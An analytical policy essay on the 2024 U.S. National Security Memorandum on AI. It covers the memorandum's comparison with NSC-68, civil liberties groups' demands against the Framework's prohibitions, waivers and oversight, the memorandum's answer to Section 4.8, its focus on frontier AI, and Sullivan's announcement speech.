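U.S. officials told CSIS that some of the early national security strategy papers on nuclear and space technology had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS gave NSC-68 as an example but did not make clear whether the officials had named it. When Allen raised the comparison in December 2024, Buchanan said the drafters would not put themselves in that category, but that they did consider AI a technology on a par with the earlier ones.

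NSC-68 was a report on American strategy toward the Soviet Union. President Truman asked for it in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and a group from the State and Defense Departments under Paul Nitze finished it in April. The group argued that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world and would soon have enough nuclear weapons to devastate the United States in a surprise attack. It recommended a rapid buildup of nuclear and conventional arms. Truman first asked what the program would cost, then adopted the report's conclusions as policy in September, after the Korean War had begun. Military spending roughly tripled over the next few years.

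The two efforts were alike mainly in purpose. In each, a president asked officials from several departments to work out what a new technology meant for national security, and they answered with a broad strategy for competing with a rival power. Both groups also thought they had little time. Nitze's group treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger, and Chhabra said in June 2024 that AI might gain "world historic" capabilities within two or three years.

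The memorandum differs from NSC-68 more than it resembles it. Unlike NSC-68, it does not call for a massive arms buildup, as CSIS acknowledged. It also never names China, whereas NSC-68 is about the Soviet Union throughout. Although CSIS describes NSC-68 as published in 1950, the government kept it top secret until 1975, so it was not written for companies, allies or the public. NSC-68 was written mainly to persuade the president and his senior officials, while the memorandum records decisions the president had already made and gives agencies specific tasks.

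Buchanan also pointed out that the Pentagon and, to some degree, the intelligence agencies paid for the development of nuclear weapons, spacecraft, radar and the early internet, so the government understood those technologies well and could steer them. Once Truman had approved the buildup and Congress had paid for it, the government could order more bombs from a weapons program it controlled. Private companies, by contrast, developed frontier AI with their own money, and Buchanan said the government had very little control over what they released. The 2024 drafters could tell agencies to hire experts, buy models, test them and help protect them from spies, but they could not order the companies to build a particular system.

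The drafters often compared AI to the use of earlier technologies rather than to an arms buildup. In June 2024 Chhabra said that calling AI a "force multiplier" was like calling electricity one in the late nineteenth century. In his later interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan used the example of the tank, which Britain and France developed during the First World War but Germany learned to use most effectively in the Second. He feared that American companies would invent the best AI but another country's military would be the first to learn how to fight with it.

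## The safeguards that civil liberties groups sought and the ones the government adopted

In the summer of 2024, twelve organizations and three individual experts wrote to Sullivan and Reed about the safeguards they wanted in the memorandum. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center for Justice, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. The Brennan Center's copy of the letter is undated, but EPIC (2024) announced it on July 23, three days before the proposed memorandum was due. If the White House received it that week, the staff had little time to change the proposal, although Biden did not sign the memorandum for another three months.

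The signatories wanted the protections in M-24-10, the civilian guidance that excluded national security systems, to be the minimum for those systems too. They pointed out that some systems serve both law enforcement and national security, such as those used for monitoring at ports of entry, and that agencies across the government license the same commercial AI products. They also argued that many security programs had never been shown to work, even before agencies added AI to them.

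Their other main concern was who would check the agencies. The letter asked for regular reports to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. It urged the administration to work with Congress on outside oversight, arguing that the security agencies should not be allowed to "grade [their] own homework." It also listed eight kinds of AI use that the government should ban or heavily restrict, from mass surveillance to choosing targets for military strikes.

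### How the Framework sorted uses of AI

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI used as part of a national security system. It banned nine uses, some outright and others unless the agency met certain conditions, and required safeguards for a larger group of "high-impact" uses.

Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to unlawfully burden free speech or the right to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage someone because of traits such as race, sex or religion. They could not infer a person's ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or political views from biometric data alone. They could infer emotions only for a "lawful and justified reason," such as the health of consenting government staff. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration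 status. A human had to stay involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The other two prohibitions were conditional. An agency could circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output if it warned readers clearly enough. It could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if trained staff oversaw the estimates and the agency had rigorously tested the system.

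A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to, for example, national security, human rights, privacy or safety. The Framework presumed this for several activities, including:

- identifying or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, an insider threat or another threat to national security, where this could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status;
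- designing or handling certain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- deploying some kinds of malicious software that spread or rewrite themselves without human oversight.

It also presumed that activities on OMB's civilian list were high-impact, but only if they took place in the United States, affected US persons, or concerned immigration or entry to the country. Autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Department heads could add categories and had to publish any that were unclassified.

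Each agency needed a Chief AI Officer and a governance board of senior officials, including those responsible for privacy and civil liberties. The Chief AI Officer had to oversee compliance with the safeguards and decide whether to waive them for particular systems, but was also responsible for removing barriers to using AI.

### A face-matching program, from classification to waiver

In the earlier example, an intelligence agency buys a commercial program to match faces in photographs from abroad against its files. Its analysts might want to use the matches to help decide whom to classify as a suspected terrorist. The Framework applies because the program is part of a national security system.

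The agency would first check the prohibitions. It could match a face to a name, but could not use the program to guess someone's religion from their face or to track people photographed at a protest solely because they had protested.

Next the agency would decide whether the use was high-impact. The category for real-time identification would not apply to old photographs, and the link to OMB's list would not cover a foreigner abroad with no immigration case. But the matches would significantly influence whether the agency labeled someone a terrorist, which could affect that person's safety or liberty. The use would therefore be presumed high-impact under the Framework, whatever the person's nationality.

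The agency would then have to carry out the minimum practices before using the program:

1. It would write an assessment of the program's purpose, benefits and risks, including whether it did the job better than the alternatives, such as analysts comparing photographs by eye.
2. It would examine the data. If the vendor would not share its training photographs, the agency would have to obtain an adequate description of them and consider whether they covered the blurred or badly lit pictures its analysts receive.
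3. It would test the program in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it.
4. It would check whether the program made significantly more errors for some demographic groups, and reduce any harmful bias.
5. It would train the analysts to recognize the program's typical mistakes and not to rely on it too much, and make particular people accountable for the decisions.

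If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the program. Otherwise it could use the program, but it had to keep monitoring the results and list the program in a yearly inventory of high-impact uses for the National Security Advisor.

If the agency learned of a planned attack and wanted to use a new version before it finished comparing error rates, the Chief AI Officer could waive that comparison for up to a year. The Chief AI Officer would first have to consult the privacy and civil liberties officers or other relevant officials, and explain in writing why completing the comparison would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The other practices would still apply.

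The officer could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to the agency's leadership immediately and to the department head and the National Security Advisor within three days. The officer could renew the waiver after reviewing it. No one outside the agency, including the National Security Advisor, had to approve it. The intelligence agencies' published total of waivers would rise by one, but the Framework did not require the agency to tell a wrongly matched person about the waiver or the program.

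A Chief AI Officer could waive the minimum practices but not the prohibitions, although the NSC's Deputies Committee could amend the list of prohibitions.

### The letter's demands and the final text

The table compares the Brennan Center's copy of the letter with the Framework and the memorandum. "Partly adopted" means the final text met part of a demand or met it with significant exceptions.

| Demand in the letter | Provision in the final documents | Result |
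|---|---|---|
| M-24-10's protections as a minimum | Similar assessments, testing and monitoring, but no general right to notice or appeal | Partly adopted |
| Clear governance structures | A Chief AI Officer and a governance board in each agency | Adopted |
| Public information on which systems the rules cover, their uses and safeguards | Public rules, added categories and waiver totals, but no public inventory | Partly adopted |
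| Regular reports to Congress, the oversight board and the NSC | Inventories for the National Security Advisor; waiver details in existing yearly reports that go to Congress and the board | Partly adopted |
| Stronger internal privacy and civil liberties offices | A defined role and a duty to fund it adequately, but no power to block a system | Partly adopted |
| Waivers only where strictly necessary and for a limited time | A one-year limit, but with renewals and broad grounds | Partly adopted |
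| Work with Congress on external oversight | No provision | Not adopted |
| Detailed risk management standards | A list of minimum practices for high-impact uses | Adopted |
| A check that agencies' own standards are as strict as OMB's | The National Security Advisor sees departments' guidance before they issue it, but need not approve it | Partly adopted |
| Procurement rules in line with M-24-10 | A working group to recommend changes, including ways to measure safety and trustworthiness | Partly adopted |
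| Standards that address algorithmic fairness | A duty to look for unequal performance across groups and reduce harmful bias | Adopted |
| Adherence to domestic and international law | An explicit requirement in both documents | Adopted |
| Bans or heavy restrictions on eight kinds of use | Narrow bans on some and safeguards for others | Partly adopted |
| Data collection limited to what a program needs | A duty to write guidelines on data, without that limit | Not adopted |

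No official is known to have credited the letter with any of these provisions, and some of the overlap has other likely causes. In June, a month before EPIC announced the letter, Bitar had already raised the possibility of a shared list of prohibited uses. The memorandum also required the Framework to be as consistent as possible with OMB's guidance, which the letter's signatories were using as their baseline.

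The Framework differed most from M-24-10 in whom it protected. M-24-10 gave members of the public notice and human review in certain cases, but the Framework reserved similar protections for federal employees, service members and people with a job offer. Under the Framework, an intelligence officer who lost a security clearance partly because of an AI system could expect to be told, but a traveler whom the same agency put on a watchlist that way could not.

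A smaller gap also seems to have remained. The Framework did not cover the intelligence agencies' ordinary systems, which M-24-10 had exempted, so AI on an intelligence agency's unclassified personnel system was probably subject to neither set of required practices.

Of the eight uses in the letter, the government came closest to banning emotion recognition. It did not ban AI that helps select targets. When a reporter on the White House press call asked about the safety of AI targeting, the officials referred to the Framework, the political declaration on military AI and Directive 3000.09. The directive does not cover software that only suggests targets. Such software would probably have counted as high-impact under the Framework's general definition, since a mistake could kill someone, but the list of presumed high-impact uses did not mention it.

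### Criticism of the prohibitions

Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* collected short expert responses to the documents soon after their release. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, whose organizations had both signed the letter, thought most of the prohibitions were too narrow. Both cited the ban on targeting people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights. An agency can usually point to some other reason for its interest in a person, however vague, and the ban then doesn't apply.

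Other prohibitions had a similar weakness. A rule against "unlawfully" suppressing speech forbids only what the law already forbids. One of the officials on the press call conceded that the prohibitions were "not surprising." The same official argued that clear limits speed up adoption. That is a reasonable case for restating the law in one place, where a program manager can find it, but it does not address the objection that an agency could easily avoid the ban on targeting people for their speech.

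The high-impact rules offer better protection than the prohibition. An agency that cited a second reason for monitoring an American's social media posts would escape the prohibition but would still have to assess, test and monitor the system. Patel found these rules more interesting than the bans and thought they broadly resembled OMB's. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, also found the Framework more promising than the memorandum. He was encouraged that it listed prohibited uses at all, but wondered whether the exceptions would be rare or would become large loopholes.

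### Self-policing and reports to Congress

On the day of the release, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the government was relying too much on agencies to police themselves (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*). Patel also doubted internal oversight. She wrote in Just Security that the Department of Homeland Security's privacy and civil rights offices had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists, because they had weak authority and little support from the department's leaders.

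The Framework did give the internal offices some help. Department heads had to ensure that oversight officials had enough information, expertise and funding. Staff had to be able to report misuse, and someone outside the development team had to evaluate high-impact systems. However, that evaluator could be the Chief AI Officer, who was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. All these checks operated inside the executive branch, and most operated inside the agency that wanted to use the system.

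No official is known to have responded directly to the criticism about outside oversight. Reporters did not raise it on the press call, which took place before they had the documents. At CSIS in December 2024, Buchanan defended the administration's approach by arguing that "you can go faster when you go safer," citing safety standards that allowed trains to run faster. That argument supports having rules but does not address who should enforce them.

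Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser to the NSC, called security agencies' use of AI a "double black box" because the algorithms are hard to understand and the operations are secret. She argued that agencies should therefore have to justify their decisions to people not closely involved in the work. She noted that the memorandum required several reports to the president or the National Security Advisor but none to Congress.

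Deeks was right about the memorandum, but she wrote as if officials had yet to draft the Framework, which contained a partial answer. The Framework required privacy and civil liberties officers to include every waiver, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence, in the annual reports they already made under a 2007 law. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, those reports go to the agency head, to congressional committees including the judiciary and intelligence committees, and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Toomey was also right that neither document mentioned the board, but the board would have received information about waivers through these reports.

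This was still much less than the letter had requested. The Framework did not require agencies to send their inventories to Congress, so lawmakers could have learned more about a system that had a waiver than about one that followed every rule. The statute does not name the Energy or Commerce Departments, both of which the Framework covered, although the board can add agencies to the list. Patel also warned that such reports had often been "sanitized," and that agencies could withhold more by citing the need to protect intelligence sources and methods.

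### Waivers, notice and secrecy

The ACLU had raised concerns about waivers before the Framework was issued. In March 2024, when OMB issued M-24-10, the ACLU said that the memo's waivers and exceptions for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut its protections. The ACLU therefore joined the other signatories in asking for a baseline that it already considered too weak.

In Just Security, Brianna Rosen, a former NSC official, read the waiver provision as a sign that the executive branch was not limiting its own power. Deeks suggested that an NSC-led group should generally review high-impact operations, as interagency groups reportedly do for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations, and that agencies should have to meet a strict standard to avoid that review. The Framework's waivers were more demanding than Rosen's description implies, since each needed a written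 justification specific to the system and could last at most a year unless renewed. But the Framework included nothing like the review Deeks proposed. It also did not define an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, so an agency under pressure could interpret the phrase broadly.

Toomey's objection about notice and redress is the hardest to answer from the text. The Framework advised agencies to have oversight officials ensure adequate procedures for complaints about AI, and the 2007 law already required such procedures for complaints about privacy and civil liberties. But people are unlikely to complain about an AI system if they don't know an agency used it on them. Toomey accepted that the timing and form of notice might have to differ in national security cases, but he did not think secrecy justified giving no notice at all. An agency could, for example, notify someone after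 an investigation had ended.

Patel raised a related problem, which was that outside groups could read OMB's rules and the Framework but often could not tell which applied to a particular program. The Framework stated that one or the other governed all federal use of AI, but it did not require agencies to publish a list of which systems fell under each.

She also warned that a new administration might not keep the documents. On June 5, 2026, the White House issued NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance," a phrase that appears to include the Framework. NSPM-11 bars security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, but it has no list of high-impact uses or minimum practices. Instead, it gave officials 90 days to issue a new governance policy that is as consistent with the civilian rules as appropriate. EPIC objected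 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies had little guidance on how to protect people's rights. It was also concerned that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens," although these protections also cover many noncitizens.

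## How the signed memorandum answered Section 4.8 and went beyond it

President Biden addressed the memorandum to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the first paragraph of the published text, NSM-25 "fulfills the directive" in Section 4.8. It mostly does, either directly or through the Framework. The main uncertainty is about foreign use of AI, which the drafters addressed largely in the classified annex. They also added work on immigration, electricity, espionage and the economy that Section 4.8 did not mention.

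The public text has eight sections. Section 1 explains why AI matters to national security, and Section 2 sets three objectives:

1. The United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. The government must use powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, to achieve national security objectives.
3. The government must keep building a stable and responsible international framework for governing AI.

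Sections 3, 4 and 5 give agencies tasks under these objectives, in the same order. Section 6 covers coordination and progress reports, Section 7 defines terms, and Section 8 contains standard legal provisions, including one that makes the work depend on available funds. Section 4.8 of the executive order was mainly about the government's own use of AI, so most of the direct responses to it are in Section 4 of the memorandum.

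### The mandate and the signed text compared

The table sets the contents that Section 4.8 required, as the White House published them in the Federal Register, against the memorandum.

| Requirement in Section 4.8 | Answer in the memorandum | Where the substance is |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinated approach to AI's security risks | Sections 4.1, 4.2(g) and 6: shared guidance and a coordination group of Chief AI Officers | Public, with common policies left to later documents |
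| Governance of AI in national security systems | Section 4.2 | Public, with detailed rules in the Framework |
| Governance of other AI used for military and intelligence purposes | Section 4.2, as limited by a definition in Section 7 | Public, but incomplete |
| Account taken of current efforts | Sections 4.1(g) and 4.2: consistency with existing security policies and M-24-10 | Public |
| Actions for the Defense and State Departments, the Intelligence Community and others | Sections 3 to 6 | Mostly public, with further tasks in the annex |
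| Guidance on continued adoption of AI | Section 4.1 | Public, but much of it left to later documents |
| Specific assurance and risk-management practices | Section 4.2(e) | Public in outline, with details in the Framework and later department guidance |
| Protection for US persons and, in appropriate contexts, others | Section 4.2, without defining those contexts | Public, with some distinctions by nationality in the Framework |
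| Continued actions against threatening foreign uses of AI | A reference to the annex in Section 1(a) and related measures in Section 3 | Largely classified |

The memorandum covered less military AI than Section 4.8 described. Section 4.8 also extended to military AI outside national security systems, such as the Army's software for forecasting spare parts. The memorandum's governance rules bind "covered agencies," which its Section 7 defines as the intelligence agencies, plus other agencies when they use AI as part of a national security system. If the Army ran its forecasting software on an ordinary business network, the software would stay under M-24-10, and the Army would not have to follow two sets of rules for one program. The definition also leaves out the Executive Office of the President, so the rules did not apply to the NSC staff's own use of AI.

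The memorandum relied on the Framework to meet the order's risk-management mandate. Paragraph (a) of Section 4.8 required "specific" practices, but Section 4.2(e) of the memorandum mostly lists the kinds of practice the Framework had to contain, such as "sufficient test and evaluation practices." The Framework supplied the details, for example by requiring agencies to test a system in realistic conditions.

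The list in Section 4.2(e) also applied to "any successor document," so although the NSC's Deputies Committee could amend the Framework, it presumably could not have abolished prohibitions or minimum practices altogether while the memorandum was in force.

Paragraph (a) had also allowed the drafters to give foreigners less protection than Americans, but they made little use of this in the memorandum itself. Its definition of high-impact AI refers to risks to human rights, privacy and safety regardless of nationality, and its only mention of "United States persons" concerns personal information in the data used to train models. Some of the Framework's categories of high-impact use do distinguish between Americans and foreigners.

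The guidance on adoption consists largely of instructions to write more guidance. For example, the Justice Department had to advise on the constitutional questions that arise when intelligence agencies buy and use AI. A working group led by the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to recommend changes to the government's purchasing rules. CSIS credited the White House with choosing the right barriers to address, but pointed out that officials had long known about them and that agencies had struggled to remove them.

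Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained why slow adoption mattered in its *Noteworthy* (2024). He wrote that the American lead in AI would matter little if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors while the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting the technology.

### The classified answer on foreign uses of AI

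Paragraph (b) of Section 4.8 required the memorandum to direct continued actions against threatening foreign uses of AI. No instruction in the public text does this directly. The closest are the instructions to test whether advanced models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These tests may show how a foreign group could misuse an American company's model, but they do not stop a foreign military from using its own models.

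The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) states that the memorandum directs actions to "track and counter" adversaries' development and use of AI for national security purposes. If so, most of those actions must be in the annex. Section 6 requires seven agencies and offices to report to the president on their tasks under the memorandum, including tasks in the annex, so the annex contains instructions as well as analysis. The government has not made public which of the seven received tasks in the annex.

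Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the drafters fully met paragraph (b). The memorandum describes the annex in one sentence, which mentions only adversaries and risks to the United States. Paragraph (b) also covered criminal gangs and attacks on allies, which the annex may or may not address.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the measures against foreign AI were proportionate or likely to work. The measures could range from collecting more intelligence on foreign AI programs to disrupting them, which would carry very different risks of escalation. A critic could read the safeguards on American agencies and point to a loophole, but the public has only the officials' word that the measures against foreign AI exist and are adequate.

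### Tasks that Section 4.8 did not specify

Announcing the memorandum in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) called it the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI and managing its risks in national security. Section 4.8 had required governance rules and a set of actions for agencies, not a strategy for the AI industry. Most of the additions are in Section 3 of the memorandum, which covers the people, chips, electricity and companies that American AI depends on.

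The memorandum made it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreign AI workers lawfully enter and work in the United States. The State, Defense and Homeland Security Departments had to use "all available legal authorities" to help bring them in quickly. The National Security Advisor had to convene agencies to look for ways to speed up visas for applicants who work with sensitive technologies.

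To protect chip supplies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The office and several departments then had to reduce those risks.

The White House chief of staff's office had to coordinate efforts to streamline permits, approvals and incentives for data centers and for the power plants, transmission lines and fiber-optic cables that support them. CSIS read the word "coordinate" as a tacit admission that much of the authority over budgets and regulations belonged to Congress and state and local governments.

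The memorandum also extended counterintelligence work to the AI industry. The NSC staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes to help agencies detect foreign threats to American AI developers and chipmakers. The committee that screens foreign investments had to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to proprietary AI techniques.

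The White House fact sheet describes stronger measures than the memorandum's public text. According to the fact sheet, the memorandum made spying on competitors' operations against the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. The public text requires only the review and recommendations, and provides for "appropriate Government assistance" to companies as necessary. The firmer orders may be in the annex, or the fact sheet may describe what officials expected the review to produce.

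The memorandum required the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers to analyze the market for AI talent in the United States and abroad. It also required the director of the National Economic Council to coordinate an assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantages and the risks to them, and to recommend policies in response.

The largest addition concerned the AI Safety Institute, a small body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The memorandum made it the government's primary contact for companies that volunteer their frontier models for safety testing before or after release. The institute had to seek early tests of at least two such models, write guidance for developers and report its findings to the president. The Energy Department led the assessment of nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency had to develop classified tests of models' ability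 to assist cyberattacks. The institute was not responsible for deciding whether a model was fit for an agency's own national security work.

One official on the White House press call described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the institute. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted eight tasks with deadlines assigned wholly or partly to the institute. He warned that the institute lacked significant funding and staff, and that its division of labor with agencies such as the National Security Agency was unclear. The memorandum gave the institute no new money and did not require companies to submit models.

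These additions did not contradict the mandate. One sentence of Section 4.8 called for actions to address the "national security risks and potential benefits posed by AI," which is broad enough to cover almost all of them. Several also extended work under other parts of the order. Section 5 already included faster visas for AI experts, shared computing resources for researchers and a program against the theft of AI-related intellectual property. The memorandum describes its instruction on talent as "consistent with and additive to" the earlier ones.

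Electricity is the clearest example of a new concern. The order had directed the Energy Department to report on how AI could improve the planning and operation of the electric grid, but a year later the White House was worried that the grid could not supply enough power for AI.

### From AI in general to frontier AI

The memorandum keeps the order's broad definition of AI but adds a narrower term, "frontier AI model," for a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance." Performance is measured by widely accepted public benchmarks, or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. A program that only finds vehicles in satellite images is not a frontier model, however accurate it is.

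The memorandum defines "frontier" models relative to other models, so one near the top of the benchmarks in October 2024 leaves the category as developers release better ones. The order had relied partly on fixed measures of size. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least tens of billions of parameters. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, companies also had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A relative definition does not go out of date in the same way, but it gives agencies no clear point at which a model stops being "frontier."

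On the press call, an official linked frontier AI to the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The written definition does not depend on a particular design, so it would also cover a successor that worked differently.

The memorandum justified its focus by claiming "a paradigm shift within the AI field" that had happened mostly outside government. It said progress now depended on unprecedented concentrations of computing power and on scientific expertise, much of it in private companies. Large language models were the clearest example. The memorandum acknowledged that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but said there was little sign that the causes of recent progress were weakening. Algorithms and chips were still improving, companies were investing more, and training data sets were growing.

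Caleb Withers of CNAS agreed that it would be reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances, even in areas where existing models had disappointed. He thought developers would probably be able to train models by 2030 with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023.

Section 1 of the memorandum suggests that shared, general-purpose AI systems may do many jobs better than the custom-built tools agencies had used for them. An intelligence agency might, for example, replace separate programs for translating messages, summarizing reports and searching files with one general model. Section 4.1 therefore directs the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to prepare to research and buy general-purpose systems jointly. Sharing would save money and effort, although a flaw in a shared model could affect every agency that relied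 on it.

The narrower focus left gaps. CSIS found that the memorandum, unlike the order, mostly ignored the AI of 2012 to 2022, which includes face recognition and many autonomous systems. Sam Bresnick of CSET noted that the memorandum did not specify which military applications frontier models would enable. He wrote that these models' value for military decision-making and logistics was still largely unproven, and that the memorandum left out smaller models that run on drones and other hardware.

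These gaps matter less for safety than for adoption, because the Framework was not limited to frontier AI. Section 4.8 had called for guidance on adopting AI in general, but the memorandum would have offered little help to an officer who wanted to adopt small models for drones.

### The dispute over continuity

At CSIS in December 2024, Buchanan said that the same people had written the order and the memorandum and that the two were consistent. He was answering a panelist who saw the work of two different administrations. According to the transcript of CSIS's *Fireside Chat* (2024), that panelist had grouped the order with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding White House paper that predated ChatGPT. Buchanan credited the *Blueprint* to Alondra Nelson and the White House science office, so his point about shared authorship is weaker for that paper.

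The moderator, Gregory Allen, did not name the panelist. The CSIS agenda lists the speakers in the preceding session as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation and Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute. MeriTalk reported that Chilson criticized the order as "full of" language about algorithmic bias. The panelist who made the remark about different administrations may have had a similar contrast in mind.

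The two documents differ in emphasis. The order has separate sections on workers and on civil rights, and in it Biden said his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people who are already denied equal opportunity. The memorandum has no such sections, and it warns about "losing ground to strategic competitors." The order required the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers to report on how AI would affect the labor market, while the memorandum required the same official to analyze where AI experts could be found.

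The memorandum's text does not show a break with earlier policy on algorithmic bias. It lists discrimination and bias among the risks agencies must monitor, and makes reducing them one of the minimum practices for high-impact AI. It also directs the AI Safety Institute to address discrimination in its testing where appropriate. Hanna Dohmen of CSET concluded that the memorandum's three objectives closely followed the administration's earlier AI policies.

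Some of the difference comes from the subject, since a directive to defense and intelligence agencies has less reason to discuss housing or workplace surveillance. It is therefore fairer to compare passages on the same topic. Both documents favor bringing in foreign AI experts, but the order presents this mainly as a way to promote innovation and competition, while the memorandum presents it as a national security priority. Both also support safety testing. The order required companies to report the results of their own tests of the most powerful models, and the memorandum added voluntary testing by the government.

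Withers also saw a shift from the order's many one-time reports to a "more sustained approach," such as a permanent capacity to test frontier models. That is true of the testing program, but the order also imposed continuing duties on companies, and the memorandum includes one-time studies too.

Buchanan was therefore largely right about the policies, though the panelist was also partly right about the priorities. The same staff can write one document to protect the public from AI and another to win a competition over it, so shared authorship does not show that the two documents have the same priorities.

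Trump's later decisions also suggest that the memorandum was easier for a Republican administration to accept than the order. He revoked the order in January 2025 but left the memorandum in place until June 2026, although the delay may have had other causes. Like the memorandum, its replacement, NSPM-11, called for faster military adoption of advanced AI and for protecting American models from theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Buchanan had predicted "far more continuity than not" between the two administrations' AI policies. He was right about adoption and theft, but NSPM-11 did not keep the Framework's specific safeguards.

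## Jake Sullivan's speech at the National Defense University

Sullivan announced the memorandum on the morning of October 24, 2024, at the National Defense University in Washington. The National War College, one of the university's schools, hosted him. Mid-career officers and civilian officials study strategy there for a year before moving to more senior posts. On the White House press call the evening before, an official said Sullivan wanted to speak directly to the "rising military and intelligence professionals" who would carry out the core of the strategy.

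The date may have mattered too, because the presidential election was 12 days away, and officers and career officials stay in government when an administration leaves. No official gave this as a reason, but Buchanan later said of the administration's work on AI that they had been "building a foundation" for something the next team would have to deal with. He was speaking in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*.

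### Eisenhower and the call for new doctrine

Sullivan began with a letter that General Dwight Eisenhower wrote to fellow military leaders a few months after the Second World War, proposing a national war college. Sullivan quoted Eisenhower's description of the college's purpose, "to develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine." Military doctrine means the agreed principles for how forces operate, such as how tanks, infantry and aircraft fight together.

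Sullivan credited this idea with much of later American strategy, including the National Security Council, the containment of the Soviet Union and détente. That probably gives the college too much credit, since it opened in 1946, only a year before Congress created the council.

The quotation suited his purpose, though. The memorandum directs agencies to obtain advanced AI and limits what they may do with it, but it does not explain how a ship's crew or a team of intelligence analysts should work with the technology. Sullivan wanted his audience to figure that out. At the end of the speech, he returned to Eisenhower and asked them to keep developing the country's "AI doctrine," though the Framework prescribed part of that doctrine through its prohibitions and minimum practices.

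### Three features that set AI apart

Sullivan compared AI with electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet. He thought AI differed from them in its speed, in the uncertainty about its future and in who was building it.

Sullivan used protein folding to illustrate how fast AI was developing. A protein's shape affects how it interacts with other molecules, so knowing the shape helps researchers design drugs. By 2018, he said, scientists had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, some of them after years of work with microscopes and X-rays. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released AI-predicted structures for hundreds of millions. He asked the officers to imagine the same pace in nuclear physics, rocketry or stealth. He also said an AI application could look fundamentally different within six weeks.

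The example does not transfer easily to military work. DeepMind could train its system on decades of measured structures and check its predictions against experiments, but a commander planning for a war that has never happened can do neither. DeepMind's system was also specialized, whereas the memorandum is mainly about general-purpose models.

Sullivan said that the scientists, executives, researchers and civil society advocates he had met over four years agreed that AI was having a profound effect. They disagreed about what would come next, and he thought the size of that disagreement was unprecedented.

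The last difference was that private companies had driven most of the previous decade's progress. Sullivan acknowledged that the Defense Department and other agencies had funded a large share of AI research in the twentieth century. He welcomed the change, partly because taxpayers did not have to pay the enormous cost of training new models and partly because American firms were competing with Chinese ones such as Huawei to supply other countries. But the change left the government dependent on technology it had not built, and officials also had to keep markets competitive, protect people's rights and prevent AI from undercutting national security. Sullivan called this a "healthy tension" that officials could manage if they were honest about it.

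### Planning for both rapid progress and a plateau

Sullivan described a range of expert opinion on AI progress. At one end, experts expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, perhaps bringing one of the largest technological shifts in history within the decade. At the other, they thought progress had plateaued or soon would, or would at least slow considerably. These skeptics still expected AI to matter, but mainly through the "last-mile work" of applying what already existed.

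Sullivan did not say which view he found more likely. He said his job was to make sure the government was ready for every scenario in between, even though the opportunities and dangers might take very different forms.

Uncertainty about how quickly models will improve is a good argument for faster adoption, because adoption helps whether or not they keep improving. If models improve quickly, an agency that takes three years to approve one will always be using an obsolete system. If they stop improving, rivals will eventually have models about as good as America's, and the advantage will go to whoever uses them best. Sullivan also used uncertainty to justify updating the Framework regularly, since nobody could foresee every new capability or legal question.

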